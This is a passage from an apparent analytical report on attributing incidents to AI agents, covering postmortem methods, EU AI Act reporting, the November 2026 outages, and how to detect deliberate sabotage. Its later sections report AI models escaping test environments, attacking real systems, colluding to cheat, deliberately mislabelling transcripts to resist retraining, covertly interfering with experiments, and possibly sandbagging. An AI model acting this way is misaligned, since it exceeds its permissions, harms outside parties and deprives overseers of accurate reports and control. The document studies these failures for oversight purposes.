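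The number of parties in the story also affected the ratings. In the fifth experiment, the researchers described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned and a tool that acted. In the version where the AI chose the means, the person's causal rating was 25, down from 51 in an earlier experiment, although the person had done the same thing. The tool got 78 and the language model 69. Participants did not have to divide a fixed total, so the person's rating could have stayed the same. The later group was older on average (45 against 38), which could account for some of the difference. In the fourth experiment, adding a developer who had skipped security tests also lowered the user's rating but hardly changed the AI's.

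These studies measure how people perceive causes, and a popular judgement about causes can be wrong. They matter for postmortems because two accurate descriptions of an incident can leave different impressions. If the retailer's postmortem gives a paragraph each to the agent's model, planner and settings tool, but half a line to the engineer who assigned the task, readers may underrate the engineer's part. For the same reason, an agent could look less important in a postmortem that names six human teams. The estimated effect of each factor, if stated, is a better guide to its importance than the length of its description.

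### What to ask about the agent

Allspaw's list of what engineers should describe can be adapted to an agent. The table applies five questions to the retailer and to the public accounts of the Amazon incidents.

| Question | Retailer | Cost Explorer | Wiki advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the agent see? | An alert and version 3 of the retry guide | Not in the public accounts | An outdated wiki page |
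| What did it infer? | The failures were momentary | Recreating the environment was best | Inaccurate advice |
| What was it permitted to do? | Change a live setting without review | Whatever the engineer's role allowed | Not in the public accounts |
| What did it do? | Raised the limit from 2 to 4 | Deleted the environment | Advised an engineer |
| What would a person have done? | Testable | Could have done the same, says Amazon | Unknown |

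Investigators can answer the first four questions from the records described earlier, though the inference in a log remains a hypothesis about why the agent acted. Permissions need particular care because what the agent was technically able to do may differ from what anyone intended. Amazon's engineer had broader permissions than expected, so a postmortem based only on the written policy would probably have described them incorrectly.

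Hindsight can distort the answer to the last question. An engineer who knows that checkout slowed will probably say they would have left the limit alone. The retailer could instead show the alert and the guide to ten engineers who haven't heard about the incident and ask what they would do. If seven choose a limit of 4, the guide probably needs correcting more urgently than the agent does. This result would be rough, because the share of all engineers who would choose 4 could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 90%. The retailer can also give the agent the same inputs many times to learn whether its decision was typical or a rare lapse.

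With an invented result for that test, the passage about the agent might read:

> On day 1 the stock-alert agent read an alert about failed look-ups and version 3 of the retry guide. It recorded that the failures were momentary and raised the retry limit from 2 to 4 (change C-4127). Its permissions allowed this without review. The change had no visible effect until day 15, when a promotion made half of all database attempts fail. We estimate that the promotion alone would have raised the database's response time from 2.1 to 6.3 service times, and that the higher limit raised it to 14.3. Seven of ten engineers who saw the same alert and guide chose the same limit.

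The passage identifies the agent's part in the slowdown without calling the agent the root cause. It also avoids the phrase "the agent failed to consider the promotion", which would imply that the agent could have known about it. If the agent could have known, the postmortem should explain how.

### What EU rules ask

A company usually decides for itself how certain it must be before it names an AI system in a postmortem, but the European Union's AI Act sets a legal standard for some incidents. Article 3(49) of the Act, as adopted in 2024, defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The word "indirectly" means that a company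 cannot exclude an AI system merely because a person took the last step, as in cases like the wiki advice.

Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk AI system must report a serious incident once it has established a causal link with the system or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link". The Act doesn't define reasonable likelihood as a percentage, but the standard is plainly lower than proof. A change record, a plausible mechanism and a matching time might be enough, even without a controlled comparison. The 2024 text also sets a general limit of 15 days from when the provider or the organisation using the system becomes aware of the incident, with shorter limits for deaths and for disruption of critical infrastructure. Because the limit doesn't run from the agent's action, a long delay before the incident is discovered does not excuse the provider from reporting.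 The provider may send an incomplete report first.

Article 73 also requires providers to inform the authorities before they alter the AI system during an investigation in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. An engineer who immediately retrained the agent or rewrote its instructions could destroy the evidence needed to answer the questions above.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments published on 24 July, kept the Act's general application date of 2 August 2026 but postponed several parts. According to the amended text in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, the sections that classify systems as high-risk and set their requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I. Article 73 was not postponed, so it appears to have applied since August. But it covers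 only high-risk systems, and the rules defining those systems do not apply yet, so the duty may have little practical effect before December 2027.

The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) opened a consultation that ran until 7 November 2025. The draft guidance explains the definitions, gives examples and covers the overlap with other reporting laws. It predates the postponement, so its August 2026 starting date does not reflect the amended timetable.

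The retailer would probably have nothing to report even after 2027, since a slow checkout is not one of the listed harms. An agent that adjusts settings at a power company might fall outside the duty too. For critical infrastructure, the Act's high-risk category covers "safety components", but a recital in the Omnibus excludes systems intended solely for purposes such as performance optimisation, service efficiency or automation. An agent that tunes retry limits seems to fit that exclusion, even if one of its changes eventually contributes to a blackout.

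Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, under a chapter of the EU AI Act that has applied since August 2025. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI informed the AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that the Act required a report in that case but may not in future ones.

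## When many services fail within days, does that point to one cause?

A postmortem normally covers one incident, but in November 2026 several large American organisations had failures within six days, and many people suspected that AI had caused them all. Microsoft 365 had an outage on 12 November. The next day the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, grounded flights nationwide for almost five hours. JPMorgan Chase and United Airlines had trouble on 16 November. On 17 November a classified network at the National Security Agency (NSA) was offline, and several Apple services failed.

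### How the FAA's explanation changed

The ground stop is the best documented of these failures after Microsoft's, and the official explanation changed repeatedly in under three weeks.

| Date | Who | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 13 November | FAA | Communication issues |
| 13 November | Officials in Washington | New technology overloaded older equipment |
| By 16 November | FAA | A flood of connection attempts, with a new router under investigation |
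| 30 November | L3Harris, the network contractor | Two incompatible types of router |
| 1 December | Bryan Bedford, head of the FAA | Bad installation of a router |
| 2 December | Sean Duffy, transportation secretary | Wrong configuration and inadequate monitoring |

The FAA at first gave no cause for the communication issues. CBS News' *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights* (2026) cites sources who blamed a network update that led to a reboot and a crash. Scribner (2026), in *What we know about what caused the FAA's nationwide ground stop*, reports that investigators then traced the flood of network traffic to two possible origins, a radio facility in El Dorado, Arkansas, and a radar site in Amarillo, Texas. L3Harris had been putting a new router into service at El Dorado. The network stabilised when L3Harris blocked traffic from both sites.

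That recovery is good evidence that traffic from the two sites kept the network unstable. But we can learn little from it about why the traffic began, because blocking a site removes the effects of every fault there at once.

The later accounts disagree on this point. L3Harris (2026) announced that it had identified the cause together with its suppliers and the FAA. According to Hanson (2026), in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*, the announcement said that two kinds of router could not work together and that moving one circuit from copper wire to optical fibre made the problem worse. L3Harris asked the router's manufacturer for a software change. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which makes the device installed at El Dorado, said the device had worked exactly as configured. It also said that it doesn't make the router that needs the change, according to Burke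 (2026), in *L3Harris Technologies*.

Bedford told Congress that a fault in the main fibre line had kept the router from configuring itself properly, according to ABC News' *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop* (2026). Duffy blamed L3Harris but admitted that the FAA should have supervised it better. His department then asked its inspector general to investigate the company, according to ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026). L3Harris welcomed the investigation but disputed Duffy's claim that it had failed to hand over network test logs.

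These accounts could all be true at once. The incompatibility may have been a latent defect that the work on the fibre line triggered, and poor monitoring may have been why nobody stopped the flood sooner. But apart from Duffy's admission, each party has stressed a factor that somebody else controls.

Officials also said that the same kind of device had gone into the network at least 68 times before without trouble, as Funk (2026), in *FAA leader to face Congress*, reports. The device alone was therefore probably not enough to cause a flood. A rare fault is still possible. If each installation goes wrong with probability q, the chance of 68 successes in a row is

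(1 − q)⁶⁸,

which stays above 5% until q reaches about 4.3%. Engineers could learn more by rebuilding the El Dorado connection in a laboratory and varying the configuration, the fibre fault and the older router, separately and in combination.

### What the other organisations said

Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Homeland Security chief floats AI as the cause of outages* that Chase blamed a software bug, and that an FBI official traced the trouble to a software release from earlier the same day. Customers of Bank of America, Wells Fargo and US Bank also reported delays, but on transactions involving Chase, so Chase may have been the only one of the four banks that failed.

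United cited only a technology problem. The NSA referred to "temporary degradation during scheduled routine maintenance", and *Classified NSA communications network down, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported a possible link to a series of software upgrades. Apple's services failed after an internal update, according to *Classified communications network at the National Security Agency goes down* (Tucker and Toropin, 2026).

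Most of these explanations involve a recent change, which is weak evidence of a common cause because changes precede a large share of outages in any month.

### Rogue AI, rushed patches or coincidence

Markwayne Mullin, the Homeland Security secretary, took several positions within days. When a reporter asked on the evening of the ground stop whether he could rule out a cyberattack or a rogue AI, he answered that the problem looked "mechanically driven" (Funk and Weissert, 2026, *Trump administration blames 'overloaded' systems for ground stop*). Duffy said that the FAA's new AI system for predicting problems had no connection to the equipment that failed.

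Three days later Mullin told Fox News, "I believe that it's the SI," using the administration's preferred term for AI, short for "superintelligence". He said he got the theory from a technology-industry contact, whom he would not name. According to this theory, programs that write code and fix themselves could overwhelm slower systems. In the same interview he said he was 98% certain that there had been no cyberattack, and he called the incidents "all individually unrelated".

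A second-hand theory from an anonymous source, with no log or change record to support it, deserves little weight. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, told Lichtenberg that he shared the contact's intuition and doubted that the public was being told the whole truth. His doubt is reasonable, because the organisations whose services failed also hold the records. But a company has as much reason to be vague about an embarrassing human mistake as about an AI one.

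Wall Street executives and the NSA privately gave lawmakers another explanation, that hurried fixes for flaws found by AI had temporarily overwhelmed their systems. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises this account, which *The Washington Sun* published, citing three people familiar with the talks. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a spokesperson for Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, also linked botched patches to the bank and NSA failures. The two accounts may not be independent, since Warner's office could have heard the explanation in the same talks.

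Companies are under pressure to patch their software. Stanciuc reports that Microsoft's monthly update fixed about 1,400 security flaws in October, compared with about 170 a year earlier. Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to help 3,000 of its own staff patch flaws exposed by Anthropic's Mythos model. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that teams don't always have time to test every update fully.

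Heavy patching also produces misleading coincidences. If a bank installs patches on 20 days out of 30, two-thirds of its outages will fall on a patching day even if no patch breaks anything. The patching explanation also doesn't fit the ground stop, where L3Harris was replacing copper wire.

Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer at the monitoring company Honeycomb, thought the incidents had very little in common. She told Walker (2026), in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*, that they were cascading failures of a kind engineers have known for decades. Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, pointed out that people see patterns whether or not they are there. David Woods, an emeritus professor of systems engineering at Ohio State University, was more worried, arguing that organisations are cutting tests and safeguards to run complex systems faster and more cheaply.

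Woods's argument shows that "unrelated" is ambiguous. On an icy morning, twenty drivers can crash because of twenty different mistakes, and the ice still explains why there were so many crashes. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the failures were "distinct" in their causes. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said many organisations were patching and upgrading old systems around the same time. Both can be right, because a shared pressure would raise the number of outages while leaving each with its own mechanism. The number is therefore worth checking.

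### How unusual was the week?

Downdetector, a website where people report problems with online services, received nearly 6 million US reports in the seven days to 16 November, its highest weekly total in a year. Yet Luke Kehoe, an analyst at Ookla, told Walker there had been only three major outages in the past 30 days, compared with a typical five.

The two figures measure different things. One long email failure can produce more reports than a dozen short outages at smaller companies. Neither figure is likely to reflect the NSA's failure, since the public doesn't use that network.

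Suppose that major outages happen independently of one another, at an average of five every 30 days. The expected number in a week is

λ = 5 × 7/30 = 1.17.

Under these assumptions the number of outages follows a Poisson distribution, so the chance of three or more in a given week is

1 − e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2) = 1 − 0.311 × 2.85 ≈ 11%.

That comes to about six weeks a year, so three major outages can happen in a week without a common cause. If some of Kehoe's three happened before that week, the week was even less unusual.

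The 11% was calculated by assuming that the outages were independent, so it shows that the count is compatible with independence, not how probable independence is. The calculation also treats all major outages alike, although this week included the longest nationwide ground stop since 2001 and a Microsoft failure that lasted almost a day. If one major outage in five were that severe, there would be one every 30 days on average, and the chance of two or more in a given week would be only about 2%. But the "one in five" is invented, and anyone who sets the threshold after seeing the week can make the week look as rare as they like.

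The monthly count is a better test of the icy-road idea. If the rush to patch had doubled the rate of major outages from five to ten every 30 days, there would be only a 1% chance of seeing three or fewer in a month. The chance would be 6% if the rate had risen by half, to 7.5, and 27% if it had not risen. The count is strong evidence against a doubling that lasted all month, but much weaker evidence against a smaller increase. A surge confined to the last few days could easily fail to show up in it. The "typical" five may also come partly from months when organisations were already patching heavily.

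A difference-in-differences study would be more informative. Researchers could compare organisations that installed many fixes for AI-found flaws with similar ones that installed few, before and after the fixes began to accumulate. They would have to count the delays that spread from Chase to other banks as one failure.

### What "AI caused it" can mean

Tangermann (2026), in *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*, described the patching account under a headline that blamed AI for the outages. Lichtenberg's article appeared under a headline about an attack by "rogue AI", though it reported that the FAA, Microsoft and Chase had all given other explanations. The same few words can make any of these claims:

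| Claim | Evidence that would establish it | Public evidence about the November failures |
|---|---|---|
| An AI agent acted on the system | A change record under the agent's identity, and a test or comparison showing that the change made a difference | None, and Microsoft denied that agents were involved |
| AI wrote the faulty code | A record of who or what wrote the defective lines, and a test showing that they caused the failure | None |
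| AI found flaws that people rushed to fix | A record that AI found the flaw, a patch installed before the outage, and tests showing that the patch broke the system and that normal checks would have caught it | Second-hand accounts about the banks and the NSA |

Mullin's contact combined the first two claims, because a program that repairs itself both writes code and acts on a live system. At El Dorado, an experienced L3Harris technician installed the router. An AI tool could have advised the technician, but nobody has produced evidence that one did.

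To test the second claim, that using AI made failures more likely, an investigator would have to compare failure rates for similar changes written by AI and by people. Records of authorship would not be enough. If AI writes 60% of a bank's new code and makes mistakes at the same rate as people, about 60% of the bank's new defects will be in AI-written code.

The third claim requires evidence that the patch was rushed as well as evidence about the patch itself, because a patch can break a system even after normal testing. The bank's records should show how long engineers tested this patch and how long they usually test one. An investigator would also want to see what the AI tool showed the people who approved the patch. Amit Shah, who runs the AI company InstaLILY, told Forlini that the approver sees a recommendation but not the other systems it affects.

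Whether finding the flaws did more harm than good depends on what would have happened otherwise. If no AI had found them, there would have been no rush to patch and perhaps no outage, but if only attackers' AI had found them, the bank might have suffered a break-in. Steinhauer compares patching to closing a cracked bridge for repairs, which disrupts traffic but is better than a collapse.

The remedy also depends on which claim is true. A bank whose agent broke a live system should review the agent's permissions. A bank that broke its own system with a rushed patch needs faster testing or smaller batches of patches, and restricting its agents would not help.

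## Can these methods reveal deliberate, subtle sabotage?

Talk of a "rogue AI" in November implied that an AI system had caused the outages and that it had meant to. The methods described so far help only with the first claim. Even with a complete change history and a sound estimate of how much the higher retry limit slowed checkout, the retailer wouldn't know whether the agent misread an alert or wanted the shop to fail, because the records could be the same in either case.

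### Cause and intent

Sabotage is harm that an agent causes on purpose, against the wishes of those it works for. The edit at the retailer has at least four possible explanations, including sabotage and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend.

| Explanation | Why the agent raised the limit to 4 | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Error | It mistook a growing problem for a momentary one | Correct the guide or give the agent better data |
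| Reward hacking | Its training rewarded fewer failed look-ups, whatever the cost to other services | Change what training rewards |
| Hostile instruction | Someone planted bad advice in a page it read | Remove the text and find out who wrote it |
| Sabotage | It expected the extra load to break checkout and wanted that | Withdraw the model |

In all four cases the change history shows a change from 2 to 4, and the log may contain the same reason, that the failures looked momentary. Anthropic's February 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report* on its model Claude Opus 4.6 similarly allows that harm could come from a goal the model always has, a goal it has only in some situations, or an innocent mistake.

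"On purpose" is easier to test as a counterfactual. Would the agent have acted differently if it had expected something else to happen?

| Type of agent | If it expects checkout to suffer | If it expects no harm |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | Leaves the limit at 2 | Raises it |
| Reckless | Raises it | Raises it |
| Saboteur | Raises it | Has no reason to raise it |

One incident fills in one cell of this table at most. The retailer knows that the agent raised the limit, but not what it expected on day 1, so any of the three rows could be the right one. (A saboteur might also have an ordinary reason to raise the limit, which would make it look like a reckless agent.)

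The reckless row matters because real cases seem to fall there. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during security exercises. The instructions described the exercises as cut off from the internet, but a faulty setup had left them connected. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a real public code library, and 15 outside machines installed it.

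In July, Anthropic reported that its models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. It withdrew that account in September, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said. It now attributes the behaviour to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue its task. It found no sign of any goal beyond the task. Anthropic changed its explanation of the motive within six weeks despite having the full transcripts and the models themselves, and a retailer that rents its agent from a supplier will have much less evidence.

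### Why a flag for sabotage is usually wrong

Suppose the retailer's agents make 10,000 changes a month, of which 100 do harm by accident and 1 does harm by design. Investigators first pick out the 101 harmful changes. They then apply a test that catches 90% of sabotage and wrongly flags 5% of accidents. In an average month they can expect

1 × 0.90 = 0.9 true flags

100 × 0.05 = 5 false flags,

so the probability that a flag is right is

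0.9 / (0.9 + 5) = 15%.

The test is good, but accidents are so much more common than sabotage that even a small error rate produces more false flags than true ones.

The same calculation in odds is useful when there are several pieces of evidence. Before the test, the odds that a harmful change is sabotage are 1 to 100. A flag is 18 times as likely after sabotage as after an accident (0.90/0.05), so it raises the odds to 18 to 100, which is again 15%. A second test of the same quality would multiply the odds by another 18 and bring the probability to 76%, but only if the two tests' errors are independent. If both tests rely on the agent's written reasoning and one wrongly flags an accident, the other probably will too.

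Attribution cannot establish intent, but it helps in a search for sabotage by identifying the harmful changes first, so that investigators can test only those. If they instead ran the test on all 10,000 changes, and it also wrongly flagged 5% of the harmless ones, they would get about 500 false flags a month, and only about 1 flag in 560 would be right.

In practice, nobody knows the two most important numbers, which are how often sabotage happens and how often the method detects it. If sabotage happens once in ten months instead of once a month, fewer than 2% of flags are correct, and if it never happens, every flag is false. To measure the 90% detection rate, researchers need known cases of sabotage. For now, these come mainly from staged scenarios, where a model may behave differently than it does in real work.

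### Pooling incidents across copies of one model

Many copies of the same model may be working at once, at one company or across thousands. If the model has a tendency to do harm, all of its copies probably share it, so investigators can look for a pattern across incidents that reveal little on their own.

Suppose copies of the retailer's agent have set 20 limits wrongly, and each error could have put either too much load on the database or too little. If the direction were a matter of luck, both would be equally likely. We could conclude nothing from a single error towards too much load, but luck would produce 16 or more such errors out of 20 only 0.6% of the time.

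That figure assumes 20 independent errors. Suppose instead that the copies all read the same retry guide, and that their errors have a correlation of 0.5. The correction used earlier for requests that share a decision gives

1 + (20 − 1) × 0.5 = 10.5,

so the 20 errors carry about as much information as two.

Agents can also influence one another directly. When OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July, about 1,200 agents in separate test environments had been using an unsanctioned message board to help each other cheat, and 700 of them joined the attack (Greenblatt, 2026). Counting these as 700 independent decisions to attack would badly overstate the evidence about what one such agent does on its own.

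Re-running one incident many times has the same problem. Anthropic says that extra samples from the same point in a transcript add little precision because they are highly correlated. In another of its incidents, an unreleased research model recognised the name of a real company and stopped its attack. When the researchers replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs. If each stretch of ten actions were an independent chance to stop, the model would stop within 20 stretches 68% of the time. If its decisions were closely correlated, it might never stop. Anthropic does not know which assumption is closer to the truth.

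How the incidents were chosen also matters, because a pool that contains only incidents somebody found suspicious will show a pattern whether or not one exists. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the Hugging Face attack with Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The investigators had planned one two-day visit to OpenAI but returned twice, first to resolve questions about how the company had compiled the data and then to work with a more complete set of transcripts.

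Even a perfect pool of incidents can rule out luck as the reason errors lean one way, but it cannot separate misconceptions from bad intentions, because copies of a model would share either. Investigators can narrow down the cause by comparing incidents from unrelated teams with different instructions and guides. A misleading page cannot explain errors by copies that never read it, though a mistaken belief from training still can.

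### What could count as evidence of intent

The simplest sign of sabotage is errors that always have the same kind of effect. If the retailer's agents only make mistakes that add load, the pattern is worth investigating. It may be innocent if the agents receive alerts about failed look-ups but not about load, because they would then never have had a reason to lower a limit.

Loose instructions can have a similar effect. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, gave AI models transcripts in which another model had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, and asked them to judge whether that model had complied with its operator. The right answer was always no, but Claude Mythos Preview answered wrongly in 28% of calls even when the prompt stated no consequence for the label. Judges that erred often reasoned that the refusal complied with some higher rule,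 a misreading that need not be dishonest.

Changing who gains or loses from a label provides stronger evidence. In another version of the prompt, Lynch and colleagues told the judge that transcripts labelled non-compliant would be used to train such refusals out of future models. Mythos Preview then gave the wrong label in 86% of calls. When they reversed the consequence, so that the *compliant* label would have this effect, the figure fell to 17%. For Claude Opus 4.8, it fell from 74% to 3%. The transcripts and correct labels stayed the same, so misunderstanding the transcripts cannot explain the difference. Some judges also wrote that they were choosing the wrong label because of what the correct one would lead to.

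This is probably the clearest experimental evidence of a model deliberately giving its operator a wrong result. The harm is small and the motive arguably kind, since the judges were protecting refusals to help with mass surveillance or with experiments meant to distress AI systems. Some also interpreted the prompt as an attempt at manipulation. In a further test, the judges had the honest option of declining to give a label. Most Claude judges declined most of the time, but several still returned the false label, in up to 27% of calls.

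An operator will rarely see such a clear contrast. Suppose the retailer's agent makes twice as many harmful mistakes with software from a competitor of the agent's developer as with other software. The difference could be deliberate, or the agent may have seen fewer examples of the competitor's software in training.

Investigators can also give a different model the same tasks. In a simulated AI laboratory, Lynch and colleagues asked twelve models to run an experiment that raised ethical objections. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with the work in 11 of 20 runs while presenting it as legitimate. Kimi K2.6 acted covertly once, and the other ten models never did in 200 runs. The gap is too large to be due to chance, but part of it might come from how the scenario was developed. The researchers had refined the scenario against Gemini 3.1 Pro and one other model, and a different scenario might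 have led to covert interference by a different model. Gemini also wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test.

Comparisons between models can also mislead for more ordinary reasons. Opus 4.8's measured rate of false labels rose from 50% to 74% when the researchers gave it more room to finish its reasoning. If a second model makes the same harmful change, that doesn't clear the first, since both may have learned the same bad habit. The ranking of models can also depend on the incident. When Anthropic had models continue the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident from just before a harmful step, Mythos 5 held back in about 23% of replays and the newer Opus 5 in all of them. But on the research model's transcript, Opus 5 hardly ever held back. These replays may not show how each model would have behaved from the start, because it was continuing work that another had begun.

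The most direct method is to replay the agent's decision with one feature of the context changed. Anthropic did this at the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing its package. Adding signs that the internet connection was real raised the share of replays in which the model acknowledged this from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. Only an explicit statement that the system was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route. This fits the reckless row of the earlier table, because a saboteur should have become more eager as the harm became more real, and a careful agent should have stopped much sooner.

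Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled its fictional target's, and the important feature was permission. Evidence that the company was a long-established business made no real difference. The model acted against the company in 69% of unedited replays and 67% of those with that evidence. A notice forbidding access cut the rate to 23%, and an explicit message from the operator cut it to zero.

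A model's behavior in a replay can also have an innocent explanation. An edited transcript never quite matches the original setting, and a model may carry on mainly because it has already started. When the researchers reminded Mythos 5 which systems it was allowed to touch, it stopped at once in 90% of replays if the reminder came last, but in only 40% if three of the model's own turns followed the reminder. An agent like this may do harm late in a long task with no motive beyond continuing its earlier steps.

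The retailer could give its agent the alert from day 1 twenty times with the promotion in the calendar and twenty times without it. If the agent raised the limit only when a promotion was coming, that would be suspicious, but it might also be sensible, because failed look-ups do more harm during a sale. To help tell these explanations apart, the engineers could add a third version in which the calendar shows a promotion and the agent can see that the database has plenty of spare capacity. An agent trying to protect sales would still raise the limit, while one trying to overload the database would have less reason to.

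Asking the agent what it intended is easy, but its answers are weak evidence. Opus 4.7 said in 75% of samples that it had permission to attack the real company, but when the researchers asked who had given it permission, it admitted every time that it had none. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm 27% of the time when told that its answer was a private note, and 13% of the time otherwise. Anthropic also used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. Their output contained hints that Mythos 5 sometimes had doubts it did not write down, but these tools can produce false descriptions, and the company calls the results inconclusive on their own.

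### Stuxnet

Humans have also disguised sabotage as ordinary failures. Stuxnet, a malicious program, damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant in 2009 and 2010. Researchers and journalists widely attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither has officially acknowledged it.

Centrifuges spin extremely fast and often break. The journalist Kim Zetter writes in *Countdown to Zero Day* (2014) that Natanz had about 8,700 of them and normally replaced up to a tenth each year, so some 800 failures in a year would have seemed normal. Stuxnet changed their speed only now and then, and the control room's readings looked normal during the changes. Early in 2010 international inspectors noticed that the plant was replacing centrifuges unusually fast, by later estimates 1,000 to 2,000 within a few months. They could see that something was wrong, but they couldn't tell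 from the broken machines whether the cause was poor materials, bad handling or an enemy.

Outside researchers found the answer. In June 2010 VirusBlokAda, a small security company in Belarus, found the program while examining a customer's computers in Iran that kept restarting. Over the following months the security company Symantec and Ralph Langner, a German specialist in industrial control systems, analyzed the program's code. It searched for a particular arrangement of industrial equipment and left other equipment alone. In November Symantec reported that the code looked for motors running at very high speeds, and the Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, matched a speed written into the code to the centrifuges at Natanz.

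Investigators thus established intent from the weapon's instructions, which specified the conditions under which it would act. No accident would have produced such a specific list. The failure rate at the plant was evidence, at most, that something needed explaining.

An AI model has no such list for an investigator to read. Its behaviour comes from billions of numbers set in training, and replaying events with altered context is a slow way to find out which conditions matter. But an agent often leaves readable text, such as scripts, scheduled jobs and messages to other agents, and a hostile instruction is also text. A script that overloads the database only during promotions would be far better evidence than any number of slow checkouts, provided the company hadn't deleted it under its retention rules.

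### What the laboratories conclude

AI developers now publish their own estimates of how likely their models are to cause this sort of harm. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. It found several steps of Anthropic's argument weak, and based its conclusion partly on the model's weeks of public use without a major incident.

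In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) described Claude Mythos Preview as the company's best-aligned model to date, meaning its behaviour best matched its developers' intentions, but also reported some concerning actions. In June, Anthropic (2026) rated the alignment risk from Mythos 5 "very low". By August, the company had raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings to "low", as rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) explains. The August report also covered an unreleased model, Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) notes that Anthropic used it heavily for its own coding and agentic work, so any sabotage by it would probably have affected the company's own systems first.

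The August argument rests largely on one claim, that current models are unlikely to be able to undermine oversight in secret. If that is right, a search that finds no sabotage is good evidence that there is little to find. How good depends on the chance d that the search would have caught it, because finding nothing multiplies the odds of sabotage by

1 − d.

Odds of 1 to 9 fall to 1 to 90 when d = 0.9, but only to about 1 to 11 when d = 0.2.

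The summer's incidents suggest that d was lower than Anthropic had thought, at least for reckless behaviour. US Representative Casar's office pointed out in a letter to Anthropic that an incident from April went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. In August it found another incident, from January, which involved an early version of Opus 4.6. This incident was still undiscovered in the transcripts when METR was reviewing the case for Opus 4.6's safety in March. It happened in testing, not in public use, and nobody has called it sabotage, so it does not overturn METR's conclusion, but it does weaken any argument that relies on a clean record.

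Anthropic also says that its checks before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It could not find a single root cause in Mythos 5's training, but it suspects that removing some exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible contributed. It had removed them partly because they seemed to make the model lazy. If so, the harmful tendency came partly from an innocent decision that the transcripts alone would not reveal. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and to have outsiders investigate the worst, including what "motives" drove them and how training produced those motives.

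OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra behaves better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI counted about half as many flags for Astra for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. Prompted by the Hugging Face attack, it also tested whether a model facing a hard or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. It found that Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and Astra in none.

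The second result is more informative than the first. Half as many flags in the first test could mean half as much misbehaviour or misbehaviour that is harder to see, and OpenAI acknowledges in its system card (the safety document published with the model) that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. The second test judges what the model does, so it depends less on reading the model's reasoning. In both tests, a model may still recognise that it is being tested and behave better.

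The system card acknowledges that if the model tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it," as quoted by Transformer, a publication about AI. Sandbagging means underperforming on purpose, which leaves no harmful action in the log. Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, said he was very worried that Astra was already doing this on safety tasks it disliked. His worry is informed but is not a measurement. The company's published evidence supports the claim that obvious misbehaviour has become rarer, but it provides much less information about hidden misbehaviour.

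### When to pause an agent

An operator who waits for proof of intent may wait for ever. The decision to pause an agent needs only three estimates: the probability p that it will do further harm if it keeps running, the cost C of that harm, and the cost K of pausing it. The operator should pause the agent when

p × C > K.

Suppose another act of sabotage would cost the retailer $200,000, and that pausing the agent for two days while engineers investigate costs $6,000. The threshold is then

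6,000 / 200,000 = 3%.

A flagged change has a 15% chance of being sabotage. If a saboteur would strike again, the expected loss from leaving the agent running is about $30,000, so the retailer should pause it, even though the flag is probably false. A harmful change that passes the test has only about a 0.1% chance of being sabotage. The expected loss is then about $200, too little to justify a pause on suspicion of sabotage. With about six flags a month, the pauses would cost around $35,000.

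The result is sensitive to the base rate. If sabotage happens only once in ten months, less than 2% of flags are correct, the expected loss is about $3,500, and a full pause is no longer worth it. A cheaper measure might still be worthwhile, such as having an engineer make the edits while the agent keeps reading alerts and proposing changes. This reduces K without giving up much protection.

The rule's main advantage is that it doesn't mention intent. A reckless agent that is likely to repeat its mistake counts toward p just as a saboteur does. Intent still matters to the estimate, because an honest error may disappear once someone corrects the guide, whereas an agent that wants to do harm will probably look for another way.

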